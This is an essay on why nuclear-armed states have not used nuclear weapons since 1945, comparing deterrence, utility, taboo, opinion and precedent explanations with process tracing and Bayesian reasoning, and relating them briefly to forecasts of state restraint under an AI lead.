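# Explaining why nuclear-armed states did not use their weapons: the problem of evidence, and what it means for forecasts about AI

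## Why the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is hard to explain

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. Many reasonable observers expected more nuclear attacks. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote that some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. By the 1980s the nuclear powers held nearly 70,000 weapons and had plans for firing them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald cites military historians' observation that armies rarely find a weapon useful once and then refrain from using it again. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the past half century.

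The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that a leader who expects a nuclear strike in return does not strike first. This explains well why the two superpowers never fired on each other from the late 1950s, when American territory became vulnerable to Soviet weapons. It explains much less well why nuclear-armed states held back in the years and wars in which the other side had little or nothing to fire back.

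Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and for years afterwards its lead over the Soviet Union was overwhelming, yet it used none after 1945. In Korea, North Korean troops in the summer of 1950 and Chinese troops that winter brought American-led forces close to disaster, but the United States fought to a stalemate with conventional weapons. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshimas and still did not win. Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982 without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan after heavy losses. In the 1991 Gulf War, Tannenwald argues, a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in open desert and would have killed few civilians. In a short newspaper article, Schelling (2005) writes that Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez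 Canal in 1973 were perfect targets, with no civilians nearby, but Israel's prime minister Golda Meir did not authorize a nuclear strike.

The list could be longer. T. V. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state by then, among them Suez, Algeria and China's war with Vietnam in 1979. The non-nuclear side started five of them, so its leaders presumably expected that the other side would not use nuclear weapons.

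Deterrence can explain some of these cases better than others. North Korea and China had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing, and the Afghan insurgents had American backing, so a leader considering a nuclear attack might have feared a response from those backers. Tannenwald (1999) recounts in the article *The Nuclear Taboo*, which has the same title as her later book, that American officials in 1950 worried at first about Soviet intervention but believed that Moscow would not yet risk a global war. The Falklands War is harder for deterrence to explain because Argentina had no nuclear-armed ally.

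### Non-use and threats

"Non-use" here means only that a nuclear-armed state does not explode a nuclear weapon in war. Tannenwald defines it the same way. Dropping or launching a weapon counts as use, except in a test, but making threats, deterring enemies and reassuring allies do not. Schelling would say that states have relied on nuclear weapons for influence all along.

Some of the non-use since 1945 may have involved no restraint. In 1955, when China threatened the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy, President Eisenhower conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Schelling thinks Eisenhower might have been willing to fire short-range nuclear weapons at an invasion force at sea or on an empty beach. China did not invade, so we don't know whether he would have. Similarly, in April 1951, General Matthew Ridgway, the new American commander in Korea, received authority for an atomic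 strike if a major Chinese air attack came from outside the peninsula. Both episodes count as non-use, but we can't assume that a leader in either one faced the choice and declined. If the occasion never came up, there was no restraint for a theory to explain. Tannenwald grants that luck is also part of the explanation.

### Five explanations

*Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace* (Jeffrey Knopf, 2024) reviews the existing explanations and concludes that they cannot fully account for the absence of nuclear attacks. Knopf would add leaders' fear of nuclear war, combined with hope that they can avoid it. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), an interview about how they classify the explanations, Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard argue that precision weapons and the decline of arms control call for a new understanding of non-use. Five explanations cover most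 of what scholars have proposed, though Larkin and Goddard divide the field more finely. Each of the five depends on a claim about what would have happened without the restraint it describes.

On the deterrence explanation, leaders held back because they feared retaliation or escalation by a nuclear-armed opponent or its ally. Without that fear, they would have used nuclear weapons when they saw a gain in it. The best-known defender of this view, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, held that the mere possibility of a nuclear reply is enough to stop an attack. He even welcomed the gradual spread of nuclear weapons, since he thought each new arsenal made war less likely. Waltz was writing mainly about states that can hit back, so Britain's restraint against non-nuclear Argentina in the Falklands War does not refute him, but it is a problem for the claim that deterrence explains the whole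 record. The evidence is less clear than it looks even for the superpowers, because they never fought a conventional war with each other. If they had fought one without using nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation would be the obvious reason. Since they did not, they may simply not have wanted a war of any kind.

The utility explanation is that nuclear weapons offered too little military advantage over the alternatives. On this view, leaders would have used them if they had promised a clear advantage with tolerable consequences. In 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued against using them in Korea partly on these grounds: the stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the battle would frighten nobody elsewhere. John Mueller comes closest to this position in *Atomic Obsession* (2009), which argues that nuclear weapons have had quite a limited effect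 on history and have been a substantial waste of money. He goes further, arguing that industrial countries had been losing their taste for major war since the First World War, so the long peace would have happened without the bomb. Tannenwald replies that this theory addresses major wars, while the puzzle is why nuclear weapons weren't used in smaller, lopsided ones. Schelling rejects the premise of the utility explanation, saying there had never been any doubt about the weapons' military effectiveness.

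Tannenwald is the main proponent of the taboo explanation, which says that leaders held back because they regarded nuclear use as wrong or unthinkable, whatever its advantages. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about non-use, from non-use itself. The years of non-use are what the taboo is supposed to explain, so they cannot also prove that it exists. Paul, in a 1995 article, inferred the taboo from the fact that states refrained from nuclear use although no law banned it, even when an attack would have made military sense. But the same article lists many other restraints, including the wishes of allies, the morale of one's own troops and war aims that no bomb could achieve, and any of these might explain why states refrained.

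Tannenwald argues that without the taboo, there might have been more use of nuclear weapons. She claims that the taboo made nuclear attacks less probable and that the overall pattern of non-use makes no sense without it, but not that it explains most of non-use. This is a sensible claim about a norm, but it is hard to test because a single decision against using the bomb is compatible with a large shift in the odds, a small one or none. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, objects that a real taboo forbids even discussing breaking it, while nuclear states keep written strategies for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. Tannenwald concedes that the early prohibition lacked the absolute quality of a taboo, but argues that it gained more of that quality over time.

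According to the opinion explanation, leaders held back because they expected voters, allies or world opinion to punish them, rather than out of conviction. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that atomic bombs might achieve exactly what conventional ones would and still have a vastly different effect on world opinion. Later that month President Truman let slip at a press conference that the weapons were under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. On this explanation, if allies and voters had been indifferent, Truman would have had one less reason to refrain, and perhaps no sufficient reason left. The explanation has no single champion, but Paul comes closest with his "reputation costs", the damage a state would do to its own standing by launching a nuclear attack.

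Paul and Schelling, however, mainly favour the precedent explanation, also called the tradition of non-use. According to this explanation, leaders held back because use would make later use or proliferation by others more likely. Schelling's favourite text is a September 1964 speech in which President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack. Schelling took Johnson to be describing an investment that had grown every year and that a single explosion could wipe out. Paul describes the tradition as developing in steps. The weapons are so horrific that using them would damage a state's reputation, leaders who foresee this damage deter themselves, and repeated self-deterrence becomes a tradition. He thinks the tradition only partly explains non-use, and that states could abandon it if their circumstances changed.

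Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, also prefers "tradition" to "taboo", and his survey work gives one reason. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by its military utility. Those who opposed it seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent. The experiment tested members of the public, and presidents may reason differently.

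Testing the explanation from precedent means imagining the chain of events that an earlier use of nuclear weapons would have set off. Schelling asked whether the Soviet Union would have abstained in Afghanistan, or Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands, if President Nixon had used even a few nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and he answered that nobody knows. A second Hiroshima might have renewed the horror, or the weapons might have proved effective and lost their stigma. Leaders may have worried about setting a precedent even if use would not actually have led to more use. Precedent also cannot explain the earliest years of non-use, because a tradition takes time to build up, and Schelling himself could not recall that anyone in 1950 gave much weight to preserving one.

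### Where the explanations run together

These five reasons are distinct in principle but much harder to separate in the records, especially opinion. An official who reports that the world would be outraged may be weighing the diplomatic damage, or may share the outrage and find it easier to cite other people's. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department during the Korean War, seems to have done both. Tannenwald cites a memorandum in which he worried that the United States would lose its ability to lead if it acted immorally, and she also quotes his view that the weapons were "offensive to all morality".

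Scholars could agree on every fact about a leader who thought the prohibition was nonsense but felt bound by it, and still count him as evidence for different theories. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down, but he thought the restraint was real. If he held back because he expected others to object, that supports the opinion explanation by the definitions above. Tannenwald would count it as support for the taboo, which in her terms was working "instrumentally", as a constraint imposed by other people's beliefs.

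The military utility of nuclear weapons is hard to separate from the taboo against using them, even though utility looks like a purely material factor. A weapon's usefulness depends on what other weapons a state has and what its army has trained for, and the taboo may have shaped both years earlier. Under President Carter, public revulsion helped keep the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with less blast damage, out of production. A later commander who found no nuclear weapon suited to a small battlefield would truthfully report a lack of utility, though revulsion was part of the reason. The large conventional forces that the Kennedy administration promoted in Europe raise the same problem. They made nuclear weapons less necessary, but either the strategic stalemate with Moscow or a growing stigma against nuclear weapons could explain them. Tannenwald admits that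 both accounts predict them.

The explanation from precedent depends in turn on the taboo. Some nuclear weapons are no more powerful than the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War, and it is not obvious why using one should make it acceptable to use a hydrogen bomb. It would do so only if people already saw everything nuclear as a single kind of thing, a feeling Schelling thought was somewhat beyond analysis. Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, argue in the opposite direction, that what others call a taboo is ordinary prudence.

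Tannenwald acknowledges this. She writes that the supposedly non-moral factors may not be independent of the norm, because some of them may matter politically only where a norm already exists. If she is right, no one can say what percentage of non-use the taboo explains, any more than one can say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. She still judges the taboo explanation stronger because it captures more of the evidence. It allows for material interests, while the rival materialist explanation leaves no room for norms. This advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because a theory that can absorb its rivals' evidence will always fit more of the record but will also be harder to prove wrong.

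A state with a commanding lead in AI might face rivals who could not retaliate in kind, roughly as the United States did in the late 1940s. The nuclear record is an obvious place to look for reasons to expect restraint from such a state. If nuclear-armed states held back mainly because they feared retaliation or saw little use for the weapons, the record gives little reason to expect restraint when an AI advantage is useful and rivals cannot retaliate. A moral prohibition or a concern about precedent might still restrain a state with that advantage, provided that one had time to form.

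Definitions aside, it is hard to tell which restraint mattered, partly because Paul's ten wars are a small sample. If Schelling is right that each year of non-use made another more likely, the wars are not independent cases either. Non-use also coincided with other features of the Cold War that might have contributed, including two dominant powers and a Europe divided into accepted spheres of influence. Tannenwald (2007), in *Explaining non-use*, rightly points out that scholars often study things that did not happen, such as revolutions that never broke out. But they usually have more cases to compare.

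The records are also selective. Tannenwald's evidence consists of American documents, memoirs and interviews. For the Soviet war in Afghanistan, Schelling's only evidence was that he had never read or heard any public discussion of a nuclear option. He concluded that nobody would even have thought of it. He may be right, but a lack of public discussion is weak evidence about what Soviet generals discussed in private.

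Even where the records are full, leaders often chose their words for an audience, so their statements are an uncertain guide to their motives. In March 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Taken literally, this means he felt no taboo against using them. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who wrote a history of these decisions, read the remark as more an exhortation than a policy decision, and Schelling agreed with him. Fifty years after the remark, Schelling was still not sure whether Eisenhower had disparaged the taboo or only pretended to.

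## How a piece of evidence can favour one explanation over another

Much of the evidence about non-use is as ambiguous as Eisenhower's remark about bullets. A document supports the taboo explanation, or any other, only to the extent that it fits that explanation better than its rivals.

Political scientists make this comparison using process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence we would expect if each rival explanation were true. In their 2015 handbook *Process Tracing*, Bennett and Checkel explain that the term came from cognitive psychology, where it meant studying the intermediate steps in a person's thinking. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for explaining historical events. The method suits nuclear decisions, which are few but well documented. The philosopher Christopher Clarke, in a chapter also titled *Process Tracing*,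 counts Tannenwald's 1999 article on the taboo among the exemplary process-tracing studies.

### Four tests

Collier (2011) sets out four standard tests in *Understanding Process Tracing*, which go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible, though passing does little to confirm it. Deterrence can explain restraint in a given war only if leaders believed that someone with nuclear weapons might respond. It appears to fail this test for the Falklands and pass it for Korea. Deterrence therefore remains a possible explanation for Korea, but passing the test doesn't show that fear of Moscow stopped Truman.

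Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only a little. If the minutes of a meeting showed that advisers told a president a nuclear strike would win the battle and Moscow would not react, and that he refused, saying it would be wrong, they would be strong evidence for the taboo explanation. But a president with the same conviction might never have voiced it in front of a note-taker, so a failure to find such minutes would weaken the explanation only somewhat, by an amount that depends on what normally reaches the archives.

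Straws in the wind slightly favour one explanation over another but do not settle which is correct. For example, Eisenhower's bullet remark counts weakly against the taboo explanation, and Johnson's 1964 speech weakly supports the precedent explanation. Ricks and Liu (2018) warn in *Process-Tracing Research Designs* that most of the evidence researchers gather is of this type.

A doubly decisive test would establish one explanation and eliminate all the others. The imagined minutes would provide one only if the president added that he would still refuse if every ally and voter approved and no other state ever followed his example, which leaders seldom say. Collier notes that single tests of this strength are rare in social science and that researchers usually have to combine weaker ones. He illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found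 dead. Holmes rules out the human suspects with hoop tests and concludes that the horse killed him, although the evidence against the horse comes mostly from straw-in-the-wind tests.

Elimination works in the story because there are few suspects and only one of them struck the blow. But several explanations of non-use can be true of the same decision, so ruling out deterrence and utility would not show that the taboo was responsible.

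Two readers can also classify the same clue as different tests. A knife found with the dead trainer is a smoking gun to a reader who thinks it a very odd thing for him to carry, but a straw in the wind to one who thinks it only a little unusual. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, conclude that the four categories are unnecessary because evidence differs in strength by degrees, and propose that researchers estimate that strength directly.

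### The likelihood ratio

The tool for this is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that tells us how far to change our minds when new evidence comes in. For two rival explanations, T and O, and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(T | E) / P(O | E) = [P(T) / P(O)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | O)]

P(T | E) means the probability of T given E. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which are the odds between the two explanations after we have seen the evidence. The first bracket holds the prior odds, which are the odds before we saw it. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. When this ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

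To estimate the ratio, Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to imagine a world in which the first explanation is true and ask how surprising the evidence would be, then do the same for the rival explanation. With testimony, the evidence is that a particular person said something in a particular setting. Whether the statement was true is a separate question, because the speaker may have had good reason to make it in both worlds.

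The numbers in this example are invented. Let T be the claim that a leader held back mainly because he thought nuclear use was wrong, and let O be the claim that he held back mainly because he expected voters and allies to punish it. Suppose we start at even odds between them.

We then learn that the leader gave a public speech calling nuclear use immoral. The chance of such a speech is perhaps 80 per cent if T is true. It is nearly as high if O is true, say 70 per cent, because a leader who fears the voters has good reason to tell them what they want to hear.

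Suppose instead that we find a private memo in which an official close to the decision told a colleague that using the bomb would be wrong. The official had nothing to gain from moral language. Most officials never write such thoughts down, so the chance of finding the memo is only 30 per cent even if T is true, and 5 per cent if O is true.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if T is true | Probability if O is true | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds, T to O | Probability of T |
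|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public speech | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 8 to 7 | 53% |
| Private memo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The memo is much less likely to turn up than the speech under either explanation, but this does not make it weaker evidence, because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of its probability under one explanation to its probability under the other.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound. The number of decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that one decibel, roughly the step from even odds to 5 to 4, was the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge. The speech comes to about 0.6 decibels, too little to notice, and the memo to about 8. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence needs about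 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of a thousand to one, so even the memo falls far short.

Once a leader has called nuclear use immoral in public, we should expect him to do it again under either explanation, so a second speech adds almost nothing. Ten speeches with a ratio of 8 to 7 would multiply to nearly 4 to 1 if they were independent, but Bayes' rule requires us to judge each new item in the light of those we have already counted. This is a problem for measuring the taboo by counting instances of what Tannenwald calls taboo talk, officials' references to a prohibition on nuclear use or to its being simply wrong.

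The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on which rival explanation it is compared against. Fairfield and Charman show this with Chile's repeal in 2005 of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Fairfield had argued that the president shamed the right-wing opposition into accepting the repeal during an election campaign about inequality. Government politicians told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony a thousand times more probable under her explanation than under one that credits Chile's consensual institutions, which had not changed since those earlier attempts. They judge it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under one in which the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005.

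Similarly, the State Department officer's warning about world opinion in November 1950 is good evidence for the opinion explanation over the deterrence explanation, but it helps much less in choosing between the opinion and taboo explanations.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman largely concede it. A physicist can derive a likelihood from a theory and a description of the instrument, but historians have no comparable procedure for deriving one from an archive. If they give a range instead of a single figure, the choice of range is still arbitrary. When pieces of evidence favour different explanations, which is when people most want a calculation, small changes in the inputs can reverse the result.

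The method also takes a lot of work. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Although Checkel co-edited the handbook, he worries in a conference paper that the effort researchers spend on this kind of transparency leaves them less for theory and ethics.

The reply is that scholars make these judgments anyway. A historian who writes that a memo "reveals" an official's real motive has already judged that the official would probably not have written it if his motive had been different. Assigning a number makes that hidden judgment explicit. Bennett (2022) makes this defence in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, and credits it to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys.

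In the example of the invented memo, a sceptic might think that officials often moralise in private to impress their colleagues, and so raise the 5 per cent to 20. The likelihood ratio would drop from 6 to 1.5, and the posterior odds would fall to 3 to 2 in favour of the taboo explanation. The two sides would then disagree only about how often such officials moralise on paper without meaning it, and other memos by the same people might settle that. A different sceptic might accept the ratio of 6 but start at 9 to 1 against the taboo explanation. The memo would shift his odds a long way, to 3 to 2 against, but he would still be unconvinced.

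Bennett (2014), in *Disciplining our conjectures*, applied Bayes' rule to Tannenwald's book, comparing the taboo with two rival explanations, deterrence and lack of military utility. Fairfield and Charman point out that he called the three explanations equally plausible at first glance but gave the taboo a prior of 40 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for the other two together. Equally plausible explanations would each get a third. The slip is small, but readers could not have caught it in an ordinary narrative.

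Fairfield and Charman also object in principle to testing an explanation against its bare negation, because the negation can include several rival explanations and so give the evidence no single probability. For example, "not the taboo" includes both lack of utility and deterrence. The Joint Chiefs' complaint in 1950 about the small atomic stockpile is just what we should expect if lack of utility was the reason for restraint, but it is less expected if deterrence was.

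This defence seems right, though limited. The ranking of the memo above the speech is trustworthy because almost any reasonable choice of numbers would produce it, but the 86 per cent in the table is not trustworthy at all.

### Considered, sufficient, necessary

Even a memo that left no doubt about its writer's motives might not explain why no bomb was dropped. Bennett and Checkel warn that when a case has several causes, researchers may be unable to isolate the effect of any one of them. The extreme form is overdetermination, in which several causes were present and each would have been enough alone.

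Suppose that in December 1950 Truman was unwilling to strike without good targets, to risk war with Moscow or to defy Attlee. If any one of these reasons had been absent, the other two would still have stopped him. So non-use did not depend on any single reason, and that would still be true even if archives proved that he had all three.

So a scholar who says that a reason "mattered" could mean at least three things. The weakest is that leaders considered it, which minutes or memos can establish without any claim about what would otherwise have happened. A stronger claim is that the reason was sufficient, meaning that leaders would still have held back if it had been the only one. A third is that the reason was necessary, meaning that leaders would have used the bomb without it, even with the other reasons in place. In the imagined case of Truman, each of the three reasons was sufficient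 and none was necessary.

These claims are easy to confuse, and methodologists don't help much. Clarke notes that some of them treat causes as necessary for their effects and others as sufficient. The plain taboo explanation, that leaders held back whatever the advantages of nuclear use, claims that the taboo was sufficient to prevent use. Tannenwald's more careful statement, that there might have been more use without the taboo, is a weak claim that the taboo was necessary for the record as a whole. Evidence that supports one of these claims may not support the other.

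Forecasts about AI depend mainly on whether moral qualms alone would be enough to restrain a state, because a state with a commanding lead may have no retaliation to fear. A finding that American presidents in the 1960s felt moral qualms as well as fear of Soviet missiles does not show that the qualms alone would have kept them from using nuclear weapons.

Ricks and Liu suggest a way to look for evidence about a decision that leaders never faced. Before visiting an archive, researchers should go through the case choice by choice and write down what else the leader could realistically have done at each point and what would have followed. Ricks and Liu add that these counterfactuals only help researchers find evidence and are not evidence themselves.

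Conditional plans probably come closest to being evidence. In April 1951, for example, Ridgway had authority to launch a nuclear strike if a major Chinese air attack came from outside Korea. If Truman's government meant it, it did not expect moral scruple, allied anger or fear of Moscow to be enough to prevent a strike in that event. It might still have decided against one after such an attack.

### How an option disappears

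Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, offers a partial way around the problem. A causal claim seems to be about what would have happened without the cause, which can't be observed in a single case. Rosa Runhardt, an earlier critic of process tracing, concluded that researchers must look for similar cases in which the supposed cause was missing. Wang replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find, and that different causes usually affect an outcome in different ways, such as when it happens, what it consists of and who brings it about. Given certain background assumptions, we should expect outcome Y to have some feature F if X caused it, and to lack F if something else did. Finding F therefore supports the claim that X caused Y, whereas a memo may show only that X was present.

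Wang's main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the punitive American crime laws of the late 1960s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up the issue of crime to regain control over race. The rival explanations were that these politicians were reacting to rising crime or to public resentment.

Several facts favour Weaver's explanation. Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 federal bills against taking part in riots, although property crime was rising fastest. They also routed federal police money through state governments and away from cities, a detail too technical for angry voters to have demanded. Crime had been rising for almost a decade before conservatives made it a cause, and the public gave it low priority until 1966, after the first of the laws had passed. The politicians behind the laws were largely those who had fought civil rights.

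This approach can sometimes identify the cause of an overdetermined outcome. If one boy breaks a bottle with a stone, his throw determines when the bottle breaks and how the pieces fall, even if a second boy would have broken it otherwise. Similarly, the details of an outcome that was bound to happen may show which cause produced it.

Wang's method is hard to apply to non-use, because an attack that never took place has no date or content. But Wang does discuss one case of restraint, the Soviet Union's decision not to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Bennett had argued earlier that the timing of the shift in Soviet policy fitted the lessons Soviet leaders drew from Afghanistan better than it fitted the rival explanations. The rejection of a nuclear option also has features that can be examined. Someone rejected it at a particular stage, often after particular news, and did something else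 instead. Wang does not extend the analysis to nuclear decisions, but the five explanations suggest different expectations about these features.

| Explanation | How the option should disappear | What should replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders drop it after estimates of how a nuclear-armed opponent or ally would respond | A conventional campaign that avoids other provocations too, such as raids across a border |
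| Utility | Military planners drop it after studying targets, and revive it when targets or weapons change | Whatever weapon does the job better |
| Taboo | Officials never list it, or strike it out without a study, even for small weapons and empty terrain | Conventional force, even where it works worse |
| Opinion | Leaders drop it soon after protests from allies or the press, though secret planning may go on | Something less conspicuous, perhaps just as destructive |
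| Precedent | Officials argue about later wars and other states' arsenals, and object even to a single small weapon | Conventional force, even where it is just as destructive |

In Vietnam, the United States used conventional bombing on an enormous scale instead of nuclear weapons. This counts heavily against the idea that American leaders were simply reluctant to cause destruction, and suggests that they drew a line at nuclear weapons in particular. It does little to distinguish between the taboo, opinion and precedent explanations, which all predict such a line. Deterrence is also consistent with it, if leaders thought that Moscow and Beijing would tolerate heavy bombing but not a nuclear strike.

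The timing in Korea is more informative. If the United States had permanently ruled out nuclear use after Attlee's visit in December 1950, that would have strongly supported the opinion explanation. But the authority given to Ridgway four months later shows that nuclear use was still an option. Allied alarm may have raised the threshold for using nuclear weapons, but it is hard to argue that it was enough to prevent their use in all circumstances.

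Which explanation a piece of evidence favours depends on background assumptions. A planning paper that leaves out nuclear weapons may reflect a taboo, or its author may have known that the stockpile was small and seen no point in listing them. Scholars also need to explain how each restraint was supposed to work before they can say what evidence it should have left. Wang recounts a complaint by the methodologists Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen that Tannenwald's 1999 article describes the taboo's workings only in brief phrases. One of these attributes the constraint to leaders' "personal moral convictions or domestic or world opinion". That phrase covers both the taboo and the opinion explanations, which predict that the nuclear option would disappear in different ways. A study that treats them as one mechanism cannot use the way the option disappeared to tell them apart.

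## What comparing a few cases can and cannot show

As well as looking for clues inside single decisions, Tannenwald compared four wars in her 1999 article: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She chose wars in which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fearing mutual destruction, because that fear could explain restraint without any need for a taboo. She also wanted to compare a case of use with cases of non-use, and to follow how attitudes changed before, during and after the Cold War.

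She measured the change by looking at who bore the burden of proof, the side that had to justify itself. In 1945 it was the few officials who had doubts. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. By the Korean War, officials who favoured using it felt that they met resistance, and during the Vietnam War some found it hard even to get the option studied. During the Gulf War, American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. When the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." President Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

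Tannenwald infers that a norm against using nuclear weapons, which did not exist in 1945, first made their use politically damaging, and that officials later took the norm for granted. She concludes that without it the United States would probably have used nuclear weapons at some point in the Cold War. In her opening pages she claims only that it "might" have, and the four wars may not fully justify the stronger claim.

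| War | Nuclear use | American arsenal | Nuclear-armed backers of the enemy | The norm, as Tannenwald reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Yes | A few bombs | None existed | Absent |
| Korea, 1950–53 | No | 250 bombs in 1949, 1,187 by 1953 | Soviet Union, with little ability to reach America | Emerging, mostly felt as a cost |
| Vietnam, 1960s | No | No shortage | Soviet Union and, from 1964, China | Shared by many senior officials |
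| Gulf, 1991 | No | No shortage | None likely to respond | Taken for granted |

The only case of use comes first. Afterwards the American stockpile grew, other states acquired bombs, conventional weapons improved and, if Tannenwald is right, the norm strengthened. Anything that rose steadily from 1945 to 1991 fits the pattern of one case of use followed by three of non-use, even if it had no effect on the decisions. The Gulf War helps a little, because by then the danger from Moscow had faded and restraint had not. However, American conventional superiority was also greater than ever, so the case is evidence against the deterrence explanation but not against the utility explanation.

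Japan is also an odd case to compare with the others. The United States was fighting a total war against a great power and had already burned Japanese cities with conventional bombs. Tannenwald herself calls the choice almost a "nondecision", because nearly everyone who knew about the bomb assumed the government would drop it once it was ready. Valentine (2016), in *Decisiveness*, a doctoral dissertation on who argues for nuclear use and when, leaves 1945 out of his tests partly for this reason. He adds that the damage was nearly seven times what the military had estimated, so the leaders who ordered the attack did not know how destructive it would be. Yet his introduction says that only his theory can explain 1945, and counts this as a strength. If nobody weighed the decision, the comparison has no case in which leaders considered the arguments for restraint and rejected them.

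This does not undermine Tannenwald's argument, because most of her evidence is what officials said during each war. Comparing the wars adds a trend, but several of the explanations predict it.

### Which wars test restraint

A negative case is one in which the outcome did not occur. Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue in *The Possibility Principle* that researchers should study only negative cases in which the outcome was realistically possible. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but a researcher testing a theory of social revolution would learn little from that case. Similarly, on most days since 1945, no nuclear-armed state had any reason to attack anyone, so we learn nothing about restraint from them.

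By this standard the Gulf War is a doubtful test of the taboo. Tannenwald admits that the dire circumstances in which a president might use nuclear weapons never really arose. She replies that realists beg the question when they say the United States did not need them. If nuclear weapons were just like any other weapon, she argues, a country would not reserve them for when it needed them, and she thinks the stigma explains why they are treated differently. That is a reasonable defence of the taboo as a background condition, but a president with no scruples about nuclear weapons could still have made the same choice.

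Valentine sets stricter rules, accepting only wars after 1945 in which a nuclear state fought an enemy without nuclear weapons or a credible nuclear protector, and failed to achieve its main aims. This excludes the Gulf War and leaves Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. But losing a war does not mean that nuclear weapons could have won it. Valentine reports that Soviet commanders saw no decisive targets for nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. A proper test needs a case in which a leader could have gained something substantial from using nuclear weapons and knew this at the time.

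Choosing cases this carefully limits what they can show. Suppose leaders held back in ten wars, in seven of them because the weapons were useless or the risk of retaliation was too high. A scholar who removes those seven as uninformative has three left, and in all three the explanation must be the taboo, public opinion or precedent. The three cases would be good evidence that something other than deterrence and utility can restrain a state, but not that such things account for most non-use, because she has removed the wars that deterrence and utility explain.

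The remaining wars may not be separate tests either. Imagine that Truman held back in 1950 for lack of bombs, and that every later president held back because his predecessors had. A historian would count several decisions to refrain, but only Truman's would be evidence of what restrains a leader with no tradition to follow, and his reason was a shortage that soon ended. The precedent explanation implies this kind of dependence, and so does the taboo explanation, since a norm learned in one crisis carries over to the next. Valentine's theory does too, because he thinks that armies write the disappointing lessons of one war into their doctrine and then stop reconsidering them. Only a simple version of deterrence, in which each leader makes a new calculation, would make the cases independent.

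### What 81 years without a nuclear attack are worth

The record alone lets us make a rough numerical estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2), which is small but never zero.

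A second calculation gives an upper bound on p, the risk per trial. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest p at which there is still at least a 5% chance that n trials pass without the event. A higher risk is hard to reconcile with what we have seen.

| What we count | Trials without use | Laplace's estimate for the next trial | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since August 1945 | 81 | 1/83, or 1.2% | 3.6% |
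| Serious occasions for use | 10 | 1/12, or 8% | 26% |
| Serious occasions, counted more strictly | 3 | 1/5, or 20% | 63% |

The numbers ten and three are illustrative. Paul had counted about ten wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states by 1995, and applying the possibility principle strictly might leave three.

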